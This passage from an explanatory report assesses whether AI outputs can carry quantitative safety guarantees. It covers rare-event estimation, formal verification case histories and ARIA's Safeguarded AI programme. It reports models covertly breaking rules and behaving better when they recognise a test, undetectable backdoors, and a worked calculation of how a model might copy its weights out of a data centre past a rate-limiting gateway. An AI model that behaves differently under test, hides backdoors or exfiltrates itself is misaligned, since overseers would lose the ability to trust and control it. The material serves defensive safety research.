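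This method is weak because the tester has to know where to look. If a second word is just as dangerous but never appears in the test, the estimate leaves it out. Wu and Hilton used software to search for inputs that favoured the target token, but for the rarest tokens such searches often find nothing and give an estimate of zero.

The other approach records the network's internal values just before the final output on tens of thousands of ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, producing billions of artificial records, and counts how many would lead to the target token. This can detect possibilities that no tested input triggered, but it assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

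Importance sampling was the more accurate approach in these experiments, and both approaches were more accurate than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton point out that searching for inputs that lead to a particular output won't always be the best method. A model could scramble its input so thoroughly that nobody could find such an input, though it would still be easy to estimate how often the output occurs.

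Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried a different method on the same small models. The method breaks a rare event into stages, much as a one-in-a-million event can consist of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each stage, it keeps the artificial internal records that come closest to producing the target token and generates new ones near them. Its estimates were less biased than those from the older method of recombining parts, but they varied more from token to token. The older method tended to overestimate, so it scored better when Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates more heavily.

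For a safety guarantee, overestimating the probability of failure is better than underestimating it. But none of these methods comes with a proof that its estimate is at least as high as the true probability, so they don't give the sound upper bound that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for. Parulekar and Liu also note that the earlier comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

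Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single token is also a poor stand-in for harm, because developers could filter it out. The newer *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) considers whole responses and estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful one to a given query. The method alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collects harmful responses from that version, and corrects for how much less likely the original model is to produce them. This takes fewer samples than questioning the original model repeatedly, but each estimate covers only one query.

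*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates of extreme resource consumption for ten open-weight models and two frontier models, so researchers have now applied rare-event methods well beyond four-layer networks. However, resource consumption is far easier to measure than whether advice is harmful.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to predict the results of a much larger one. A model can answer the same query differently each time. A request for instructions to make chlorine gas might get a refusal 999 times and a useful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the unwanted answer the query's elicitation probability.

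The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries usually rises as the set grows, and Jones and colleagues found that this rise tends to follow a regular pattern. As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a probability of 10⁻¹, or 10%. A developer could therefore predict a serious problem from 1,000 queries that all looked safe.

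Their method finds this trend from the ten highest probabilities in the test. They tried it on several of Anthropic's models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a test of 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

That is impressive for a forecast, but it isn't a guarantee. Across all settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. Most experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, such as a statement of which household products produce chlorine gas, because this took little computation. A model could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment that counted any response containing a key word, the forecasts were still accurate.

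Jones and colleagues never forecast failures for more than a thousand times as many queries as they tested, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much. They think the trend would continue beyond that, but forecasting for billions of queries from a test of 1,000 requires extrapolating a millionfold. They also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and that the people asking don't adapt to the model's answers.

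### When use differs from the tests

Distribution shift can turn a tiny failure rate into a large one. Suppose a chatbot fails on every prompt in an obscure dialect, which makes up one in a million test prompts. Its failure rate in the test is then one in a million. If a company launches the chatbot in a region where 1% of prompts are in that dialect, the failure rate rises to at least 1%, ten thousand times higher, although the model hasn't changed.

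A test can still limit the failure rate in use when the prompts differ slightly from those in the test. If no prompt is more than *r* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *r* times the rate in the test. With three million trials without a failure and *r* = 10, the limit is one in 100,000. Engineers might be able to justify such a value of *r* for a system that receives a few standard forms. But chatbot users can type anything, including prompts that the test would never have produced, and no finite *r* covers these.

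Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem for ordinary software. An operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knew how to measure the difference between two environments well enough to use test results from one to predict reliability in the other. Engineers could test under realistic conditions only if they knew what those conditions would be.

Users can also search for failures. A failure rate of one in a million is an average over prompts, and an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts can use it every time and post it online for others. Even a prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts. Developers can hire people to attack a model before its release, but these attacks aren't a random sample of future ones, which may use methods that nobody had thought of. The rule of three therefore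 doesn't apply, even after 3,000 failed attacks.

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported on training intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

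Longer tests don't solve this problem, because if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a billion clean trials put a bound on its failure rate only in situations that look like tests. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing test inputs from a distribution wide enough to give everything the model could meet in use at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. But any particular input would be extremely unlikely. If one realistic situation had a probability of 10⁻³⁰ in the test, the estimate would have to detect failures that rare, and researchers have only checked their methods against known probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹.

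Tests may be unable to find a deliberately hidden trigger. Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's outputs will find.

### Where a test result can support a limit

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort scanned letters by department. Staff check 3,000 of last month's letters, chosen at random, and find no mistakes. The hospital can then be 95% confident that the model misdirects fewer than one in 1,000 letters of that kind. The letters are a fair sample, staff can easily recognise a mistake, and the senders have no reason to fool the model. If the hospital keeps the same version of the model and checks a few hundred random letters each week, it has a good chance of noticing if the letters change enough to cause many more mistakes.

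A public chatbot meets few of these conditions. Its users choose what to ask, some of them want it to fail, and its developer updates it often. Developers can sample real conversations after release, which gives a better estimate of recent failures than any set of invented prompts. But they get that estimate after some of the harm has happened, and it covers only past use.

Even a correct limit on failures would not be a limit on harm, because it counts every failure equally. A thousand wrong answers about film trivia may hurt nobody, while one correct answer about a pathogen could contribute to many deaths. Testers also have to decide which answers are harmful, and that can depend on who is asking.

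## When the specification is wrong or cannot be written

The fourth premise of output checking was that an output with the specified property is safe. A proof can't establish this, because it only concerns the property that somebody wrote down. Engineers have been building verified software for long enough to learn how a system can come with a proof and still fail. There are three main causes:

- The specification leaves out part of what people want.
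- Something in the trusted base is wrong, such as the verifier or an assumption about the network.
- Nobody can write a formal specification of the harm.

Engineers can fix a missing condition or a faulty tool once they find it. Harms that nobody can specify are a more serious problem, and they include many of the harms people fear from chatbots.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These research prototypes keep data consistent across several computers, and all three have machine-checked proofs. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

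| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely saved the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool reported that any program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check was always true, so it could never detect a fault |
| The protocols that keep the computers consistent | 0 | – |

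Many of the bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment the code ran in. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. An old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one. In Verdi, a server could run out of memory and crash when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that crashed came from verified code, but the proof covered its results and not its memory use.

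The check that was always true came from a test program for Chapar. It was meant to confirm that anyone who could see the message "Uploaded" could also see the new photo, but it confirmed only that the message wasn't empty.

IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. The program handled repeated requests correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, the altered program still passed verification. If a bank relied on such a program, a payment could go through twice without contradicting the proof. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. They said they had set out to prove linearizability, which they understood not to include this requirement, so even specialists can disagree about what a standard technical term means.

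Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes and found none. This is good evidence that verification works, because these protocols are notoriously hard to program. Users of four unverified systems reported 12 such bugs in one year. The comparison is rough, since the unverified systems have many more features and users, and three prototypes are a small sample.

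Fonseca and colleagues explain the result by a kind of redundancy. A verified component can break its rule only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or verifier has a matching mistake that hides it. The surrounding code lacks this protection. The parts containing the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, so engineers know where to concentrate their tests. Tests that the team built for these parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

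### A compiler and a drone that withstood attack

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) put the CompCert compiler through a tougher test in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They wrote software that generates random C programs, each with exactly one correct result, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

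CompCert also had bugs at first. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The comparison is always true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which nobody had verified. Two more came from CompCert's model of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number. CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to cover more of the front end.

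Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the early 2011 version of CompCert. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found no case of wrong code. Later tests found faults of another kind. Replying to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, someone who had worked on CompCert mentioned several missing cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error, which is a nuisance but doesn't produce a faulty program.

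Unlike random tests, hackers' attacks are meant to do damage. In its HACMS programme, DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired professional hackers to attack drones and other vehicles. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards report in *The HACMS program* (2017) that at the start the hackers could take over a small quadcopter in flight and lock out its operator. Engineers then rewrote much of its software and proved, among other things, that it ignored any message without the right credentials. The hackers were given the source code and six weeks to break in by wireless, but could not do it.

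For the next round, the engineers installed seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that can keep programs in separate partitions. One partition held the critical code, and the other held ordinary Linux software for a camera. This time the hackers began with full control of the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but they couldn't escape the partition or disrupt the flight. They also failed to do either on a Boeing helicopter with a similar design.

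This is encouraging for output checking because the engineers didn't need to know what the hostile code would do. An AI system confined to the Linux partition couldn't have taken over the flight controls either, however capable it was. But the kernel wouldn't have stopped it from labelling a hospital as a warehouse in the camera images it sent to the operator.

The hackers' failure is also limited evidence. Physical attacks were not allowed, the programme assumed that the hardware was correct, and a stronger team might have succeeded with more time. DARPA staff helped write the account of the agency's own programme.

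These projects succeeded partly because people could say what they wanted. A compiler is correct if the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can define a correct kernel so briefly, and suggest this is one reason seL4 took so much more work. Its 10,000 lines of code needed about 480,000 lines of proof and 11 person-years, while CompCert took three person-years in total.

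### Similar faults in newer systems

AI has made proofs much easier to produce since then, but the same kinds of fault still occur. According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, provided the data is within a size limit.

This property is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged in both directions would also have it, without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't cover files the compressor didn't produce, such as a damaged download or a file made by an attacker.

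kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when its author fuzz-tested a verified version of zlib in Lean. In 105 million runs, the application code had no memory errors, which is a very good result. The tests did turn up two bugs outside the scope of the proofs. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, which makes a program unavailable to its users, and no specification had addressed it. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on and that the proofs assume is correct.

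Proof checkers can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean marked as checked. Anthropic's genuine proof of the theorem took 13 million lines. The bug, which the developers have since fixed, affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

The most disputed recent case concerns two cryptographic libraries that their makers had promoted as formally verified. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents 13 vulnerabilities in them. Nine were in code without proofs, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. *Cryspen Series* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, adds that some formal specifications were wrong, some proofs relied on unproven axioms, and the build system accepted false proofs because it didn't check them by default.

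Cryspen, the developer, responds in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that over a decade of projects, bugs kept appearing in unverified code while large verified components stayed free of them. Kobeissi disputes this. Cryspen is defending its own product, but its account fits nine of the 13 vulnerabilities and the pattern Fonseca and colleagues found. It fits less well with wrong specifications and unchecked proofs, which undermine the verified code itself.

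### Turning an intention into a formula

Suppose a user asks a language model for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses this example to show that a program can look right and still do the wrong thing. A formal specification removes the ambiguity, but Lahiri stresses that only the user can say which specification is correct.

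Software can still help to find weak specifications. One method takes a test with a known correct output, alters the output in various ways and counts how many of the altered versions the specification rejects. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had rated it "strong". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3. Here is how the specification would deal with four wrong outputs:

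| Wrong output | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's specification scores 50% on this small test. It does not require the result to include all the common elements, so a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Adding that requirement raises the score to 100%. In the full evaluation, the automated method found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that contained copying errors.

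A specification can get a perfect score and still be wrong. Both versions would also accept 3, 2, which is a mistake only if the user wanted the numbers in order. The method can only be as good as the tests and wrong outputs that people or programs think of.

Another approach is to ask the user about cases where the answer matters. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%, with little effort. But the study was small and used short benchmark problems, and the developers were still wrong about one time in six.

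Results on larger software are more mixed. Language models wrote conditions that caught one in eight real bugs in a set of large Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed. Another system turned the published standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications, and then into verified programs that read those formats. Network formats suit this approach because committees have already described them carefully.

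Lahiri works at Microsoft Research and draws largely on studies by him and his colleagues. He acknowledges that most of the results come from benchmark problems, and he considers validating specifications one of the main unsolved problems.

### Why a second job for the model doesn't remove the need for trust

Verification catches a mistake in a program only if the specification doesn't share it. Suppose a programmer misreads one request in ten, and a colleague who writes the specifications independently also misreads one in ten. Both will misread about one request in 100, and if they misread it in different ways, the verifier will usually detect the conflict. But if one model with the same error rate writes both, a single misreading can produce a wrong program that matches a wrong specification, and the verifier could accept the wrong program for as many as one request in ten.

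The model might also choose a specification because it is easy to satisfy, particularly if its training rewarded accepted proofs.

Users who no longer need to trust the model's program must therefore trust its specification. This is still progress if the specification is much shorter than the program and somebody reads it carefully. The two theorems about sorting are easy to read, but the specification of a kernel is not.

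Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI can now produce verified software much faster than people can review the definitions. When a proof took years, readers could reasonably assume that it established something worthwhile, because researchers had staked their reputations on it and their peers had examined it. Keles is optimistic about the technology but wants people to state which properties they have proved and what the proofs assume, instead of just calling software "formally verified".

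He also compares software to a car, where engineers can define what the engine has to do but have no formula for a good seat. Similarly, there may be no single definition of correctness for the parts of a program that people see and use. For safety, this problem is most serious when the output is advice.

### A protocol that must not help anyone make a weapon

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a laboratory protocol for growing a harmless bacterium in class. The company that runs the chatbot wants proof that the protocol cannot help anyone make a weapon.

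To formalise the claim, the company has to define "help". It could require that, for every possible reader, having the protocol raises the chance that the reader will make a weapon by no more than some small amount. To check this, a verifier would need to know at least the following:

- **Who might read it.** A protocol that teaches an expert nothing could supply exactly what a beginner lacks. The readers' aims matter too.
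- **What materials they can get.** Instructions are of little use to someone without the equipment, but prices, suppliers and laws change.
- **What else they know.** Two protocols may be useless separately and dangerous together, and the reader may have got the other one from a different chatbot.
- **What people will do with it later.** Somebody may adapt the method to another organism, or a future discovery may give it a new use.

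None of these facts is in the protocol. The same text could be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another, but a verifier that examines only the text must return the same result in both. To avoid ever approving a dangerous protocol, it must reject every protocol that could be dangerous in some situation. Making some weapons involves measuring liquids and keeping equipment clean, as does nearly all laboratory work, so the verifier would have to reject almost every protocol, including the teacher's.

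Allowing a small increase in risk avoids this, but the company would then need a world model that assigns probabilities to what readers will do. It would also need a very low risk limit for each reader, because the protocol could reach millions of people.

A biologist could understand every instruction in the protocol, such as "keep the dish at 30 °C for two days", and confirm that the method grows the bacterium, but she would learn very little from this about what a stranger might do with the method in five years.

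The chatbot could add an explanation, for example that this strain doesn't make people ill. She would understand that too, but she would need evidence about the strain to check it. Even with that evidence, the explanation wouldn't cover someone who used the method on a different organism. Dykstra (2026) warns in *Accountable partial understanding* that in computer security, plausible explanations can come to replace evidence. Bengio's interim report had expressed hope for explanations that people could both interpret and verify, but the protocol shows that an explanation can be easy to interpret and impossible to verify.

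Her judgement is still useful, because an experienced biologist would probably spot an obviously dangerous protocol and approve the teacher's. But it would be an expert opinion with an unknown error rate, which is much weaker than a proof.

The company could prove something narrower, for instance that the protocol names no organism or chemical on an official list. A short program can check this. However, a protocol could describe a listed organism without naming it, or use an organism that regulators won't list until next year.

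*Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda for making agents more reliable, accepts that agents are only partly specified and proposes expressing some conditions in ordinary language, or with methods that combine neural networks and formal rules. This would let the company write "the protocol gives no meaningful help with weapons" as a condition. But a neural network would then have to check whether a protocol meets that condition, so the guarantee would depend on the network being right.

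### What narrower or multiple specifications can achieve

Some researchers reply that a specification doesn't have to cover every harm to be worth proving, and the case histories strongly support this. Proofs appear to have eliminated wrong-code errors from the verified parts of CompCert, and they prevented attackers in a Linux partition from reaching a drone's flight controls. A DNA synthesiser that provably refuses listed sequences would block one route to a weapon, even if nobody can specify all the others.

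Narrow guarantees don't add up to a general one. If a company proves that its chatbot never names a listed pathogen, never reveals a password and never sends an unapproved payment, the chatbot could still persuade someone to stop taking their medicine. Proofs also give attackers more reason to look for weaknesses in the parts that weren't verified.

Another suggestion is to have several teams write specifications independently and require the output to satisfy all of them. A condition that one team forgets may then appear in another's version. It can also be useful when the specifications conflict. No program can satisfy both readings of "remove duplicates" for the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, so the conflict would show that somebody has to ask the user.

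The company could also assign each specification a probability. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants to keep one copy of each number, a program that provably does so has a 70% chance of being what the user wants. The proof doesn't make that figure any more reliable than the company's guess about the user. As with Bengio's competing theories of the world, the calculation also fails if the right specification isn't among the candidates.

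TiCoder's results give this approach some indirect support. TiCoder also looks for disagreements and asks the user to settle them, but it compares programs, not specifications. The results fall far short of showing that several specifications could capture harm. Three teams could all fail to foresee the same use of a laboratory protocol, especially if they used the same language model to write their specifications.

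AI might also help people audit specifications, and there is reasonable evidence for this in software. The automated scores revealed mistakes that experts had missed. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes random changes to a program to see whether a damaged version still passes verification. On IronFleet, the tool rediscovered the missing requirement about repeated requests. It needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function it changed, and a language model that understood the code might need fewer.

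All these methods need examples that people can confidently label as right or wrong. Anyone can see that an empty list is the wrong answer when two lists have elements in common. For the laboratory protocol, testers could collect clearly dangerous examples and check that a specification rejects them. They could not collect examples known to be safe, because nobody can confirm that a protocol will never help anyone make a weapon.

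## Where research programmes, experts and developers stand

In 2024, the UK research agency ARIA set up a programme to show that AI could come with quantitative safety guarantees, though it has since changed course. ARIA had in mind systems like power grids, which are easier to specify than the uses people might make of a laboratory protocol. In Britain, the grid's current should alternate close to 50 times a second, and engineers have good equations for what happens when a power station fails.

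### ARIA's plan of 2024

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's backing at £59m. As the programme's director, Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. He wanted to build a gatekeeper that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits, and to try it in at least one narrow field where full use could be worth billions of pounds. His examples were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, improving clinical trials and allocating channels in 5G networks.

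Dalrymple shared his co-authors' doubts about relying on tests. He added that customers build models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, which creates far more situations than anyone can test. He wanted an upper bound on the probability of harm that would hold for every plausible starting condition.

Each of the programme's three strands had to answer an objection that Dalrymple expected from sceptics:

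| Strand | Objection | Planned demonstration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians model and specify their own systems | ARIA gave it more money and renamed it "Tooling" |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification could not compete economically | A trained controller with a proven probability bound that outperforms uncertified ones, at least in simulation | ARIA cancelled it |
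| Applications | Nobody would use such systems, because ordinary AI would be good enough | An organisation using one in its real operations | ARIA turned it towards cybersecurity |

ARIA (2024) opened the first strand with a call for proposals worth £3.5m.

Dalrymple had already relaxed the machine-learning strand's requirement for sound bounds after public feedback on his first draft. The strand would also accept estimates guaranteed to be right only in the limit, as long as the method included adversarial training, in which a system learns from attempts to make it fail. The relaxed requirement covers levels 7 to 9 on the verifier scale from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and level 7 is below the minimum that Dalrymple and his co-authors had set for a strong guarantee.

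### The hope for an international agreement

Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration would make it rational for rival countries and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the world was well enough defended against rogue AI. In his simplified model of their choice, what matters most is how many years the research would take and how much of the profit from unrestricted AI the players could still make in the meantime.

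| Situation | Years of research | Share of profit | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | Deadlock |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | Stag hunt |
| What would then actually be true | 10 | 20% | Stag hunt |

In a deadlock, every player prefers no cooperation to full cooperation. In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating if the others do too. The prisoner's dilemma lies between them, since everyone would gain from an agreement but each would gain more by breaking it. Dalrymple thought an agreement could hold if people came to expect the research to take less than 15 years and to preserve more than 5% of the profit.

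In this model, a fairly small programme might matter a lot because ARIA would only have to change what people believed was possible. But the figures are Dalrymple's assumptions, and nobody has measured them. The players in a stag hunt also may not cooperate, because going it alone is safer for any player who doubts the others.

### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand

ARIA had set aside £18m for the machine-learning strand, about 30% of the programme's funding, and planned to give it all to one non-profit. It first paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, then cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline.

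In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple says that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that many of the abilities the £18m was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, so a dedicated team would add much less. He told two colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, asked why they shouldn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

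Nora Ammann, by then programme director, repeats this reason in *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the programme's thesis from May 2026. She adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, and the £18m would go into verification tools.

Neither reason is a finding that guarantees are impossible. ARIA says it still believes in the programme's vision, and it stopped the strand before the winning team started work. The programme has therefore produced no evidence for or against the second objection in the table, that provably safe AI would be too expensive to compete.

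Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for proofs about software. Claude wrote 180 million lines of such proofs within a year of the interview. The forecast is harder to judge for the strand's other aims, which included helping experts model complicated physical systems and training controllers that provably behave well in those models. So far, researchers have certified controllers only for much simpler systems, such as an agent crossing a simulated building. The rest of this work still has to be done, though better general-purpose models may speed it up.

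Faster progress makes a safeguard more urgent but leaves less time to develop one that needs ten or more years of research. If an agreement on gatekeepers is unlikely, a working gatekeeper would mostly protect the people who chose to use one. Verified software can protect its users whether or not anyone restrains the AI systems that attack it, so the change makes sense as a way to reduce harm. But it leaves the programme further from its original aim of proving a limit on what a powerful AI system might do.

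### What the programme now wants to build

Ammann argues that people can no longer check software as fast as AI writes it. In one test she cites, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. She wants large groups of AI agents to produce the proofs as well, and ARIA is paying for tools that suit these agents.

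Existing proof tools keep programs and proofs in text files that people edit. The new system would be closer to a database. An agent would have to submit a proof with each theorem, and the database would reject the entry if the proof failed. Every theorem in the database would then be true, as long as the proof checker and its axioms were right. Agents could work on their own copies at the same time and merge the results, and the database would keep their failed attempts so that others could learn from them.

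The tools are also meant to handle probability. The agents could store certificates such as the function *V* in the overheating example, together with the model of the world each one depends on. If a certificate failed in some state, the database would return that state to the agents for their next attempt.

Ammann mentions a type of specification that would limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Suppose storms give a town a 2% chance of a blackout each winter, whatever the grid's owner does. An AI controller could never keep the chance below 1%, but it could satisfy a rule against raising the chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. The relative limit is fairer, but it requires the world model to be right about two futures, one with the controller and one without it. People might also misread the guarantee, because the town could still face a 2.1% chance of a blackout.

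Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mostly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore funding research into software that helps people audit these, for example by showing them unusual cases that a specification allows. This is the right problem to work on, because specifications with a missing condition have often allowed useless or harmful programs. Existing methods work best when people can recognise a wrong answer, so the audits will probably be more reliable for firewalls than for advice.

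A regulator who receives a valid proof from a company must also be able to check that it is about the software the company actually runs, not an earlier version. The company may refuse to reveal its code. Ammann suggests borrowing from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

She leaves open how much AI can help if it is unreliable or doesn't share people's aims, and whether the most advanced models will still be reasonably easy to steer in 2030. Output checking was meant to make these questions less important. A checker catches an invalid proof from a deceptive AI system, but it can't make the system search hard for a valid one or stop it from suggesting a specification with a gap it could exploit.

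### Cybersecurity first

The programme now begins with cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA that his favourite candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals along dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. He also pointed out that in information technology, people learn whether a change has worked much sooner than in most other fields.

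The precedent was HACMS, an American programme in which professional hackers failed to take control of a drone running verified software. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS and co-wrote the account of its success, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. ARIA therefore had unusually good advice on what such a project needs, and a leader with a stake in the method.

Its call for proposals asks "blue teams" to build security software fit for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate "red team" attacks each verified system. The attacks matter because they can also target the code around the proofs, which no theorem covers. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were in such code.

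*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of the projects, Keystone. The paper appeared in November, soon after the project began, so it gives aims rather than results. Researchers at Imperial College London, the Swiss university EPFL and elsewhere want to verify the software that runs language models for customers. Requests from many customers can share one processor, and a fault might let one company see another's questions or let an attacker shut down the service for everyone. A proof that neither can happen would be a real guarantee about a general-purpose AI service, but it would not rule out the model giving customers dangerous advice.

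The early application projects laid groundwork. In one project described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a team led by the start-up HASH looked at how AI could make medicine supplies more dependable. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of how the chains operate, and picked out the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test them. A probability bound would have to start from a model of the supply chain, but someone would still have to write a specification, prove the bound and check the model against real deliveries.

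### How security experts rank formal verification

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Expert Survey* that uncertainty about which directions to pursue is one obstacle to research on AI reliability and security. Asking experts to rank the options is one way to reduce that uncertainty.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) did this for AI security, which includes protecting AI systems from theft and containing agents that might act against their owners. They interviewed senior figures, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities for importance. Seven more experts judged how difficult each would be.

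The experts ranked "Establish formal verification of security properties" ninth for importance. They ranked a national strategy to deter attacks on AI first and rules for what agents may do third. Formal verification didn't make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that combines importance with the effort required and how much others are already doing. The experts therefore seem to have considered it valuable but either hard or less neglected than other work.

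The exact position deserves little weight because, with 14 people scoring, one or two changes of mind could move an item several places. One author co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents, and the paper discloses that he could gain if readers follow its advice on formal verification. Independent reviewers examined the paper with this in mind, and the rankings came from the workshop rather than from each chapter's authors.

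Gekker and colleagues suggest proving things about the computers around a model rather than proving that the model is harmless. The proofs would show that one agent can't read another's files, that the records of what agents did are complete, or that no agent can send more than a fixed amount of data out of the building.

A verified gateway that limits outgoing data sets a minimum time for a model to send a full copy of itself to another computer. A model with a trillion parameters, each taking up one byte, is 1,000 gigabytes. If the gateway lets out at most 10 gigabytes a day, sending the copy would take at least 100 days. But 10 gigabytes can hold well over a billion words of text, so the same gateway would not stop an agent from leaking a password.

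Other experts have also treated the proof and the specification as separate problems. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international agenda for AI safety research, has one section on defining a system's purpose, another on building the system and a third on assessing whether it works as specified. It also lists the measurement of AI risk as a separate research topic. Including these topics in the agenda shows that its contributors think both specification and measurement still need work.

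### Safety cases

A proof about a gateway only partly establishes whether a model can escape. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ammann says verified software should eventually make it easier, for example, for a regulator to accept a company's safety case.

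A safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each can be supported by evidence. Suppose a company claims that its model can't copy itself out of a data centre within 30 days. At 10 gigabytes a day, the model could send out 300 gigabytes in that time, so the claim might depend on four others:

| Claim | Evidence | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway never lets out more than 10 gigabytes a day | Machine-checked proof | 0.1% |
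| All traffic goes through the gateway | Inspection of the building | 1% |
| Nobody carries a copy out by hand | Searches and staff checks | 2% |
| No usable copy of the model fits into 300 gigabytes | Experiments and expert opinion | 5% |

The percentages are invented, but a real case would have a similar mixture. The last claim is the most doubtful. If someone found a way to store each parameter in two bits instead of eight, the model would shrink to 250 gigabytes and could be copied out in 25 days, even if the proof had no errors.

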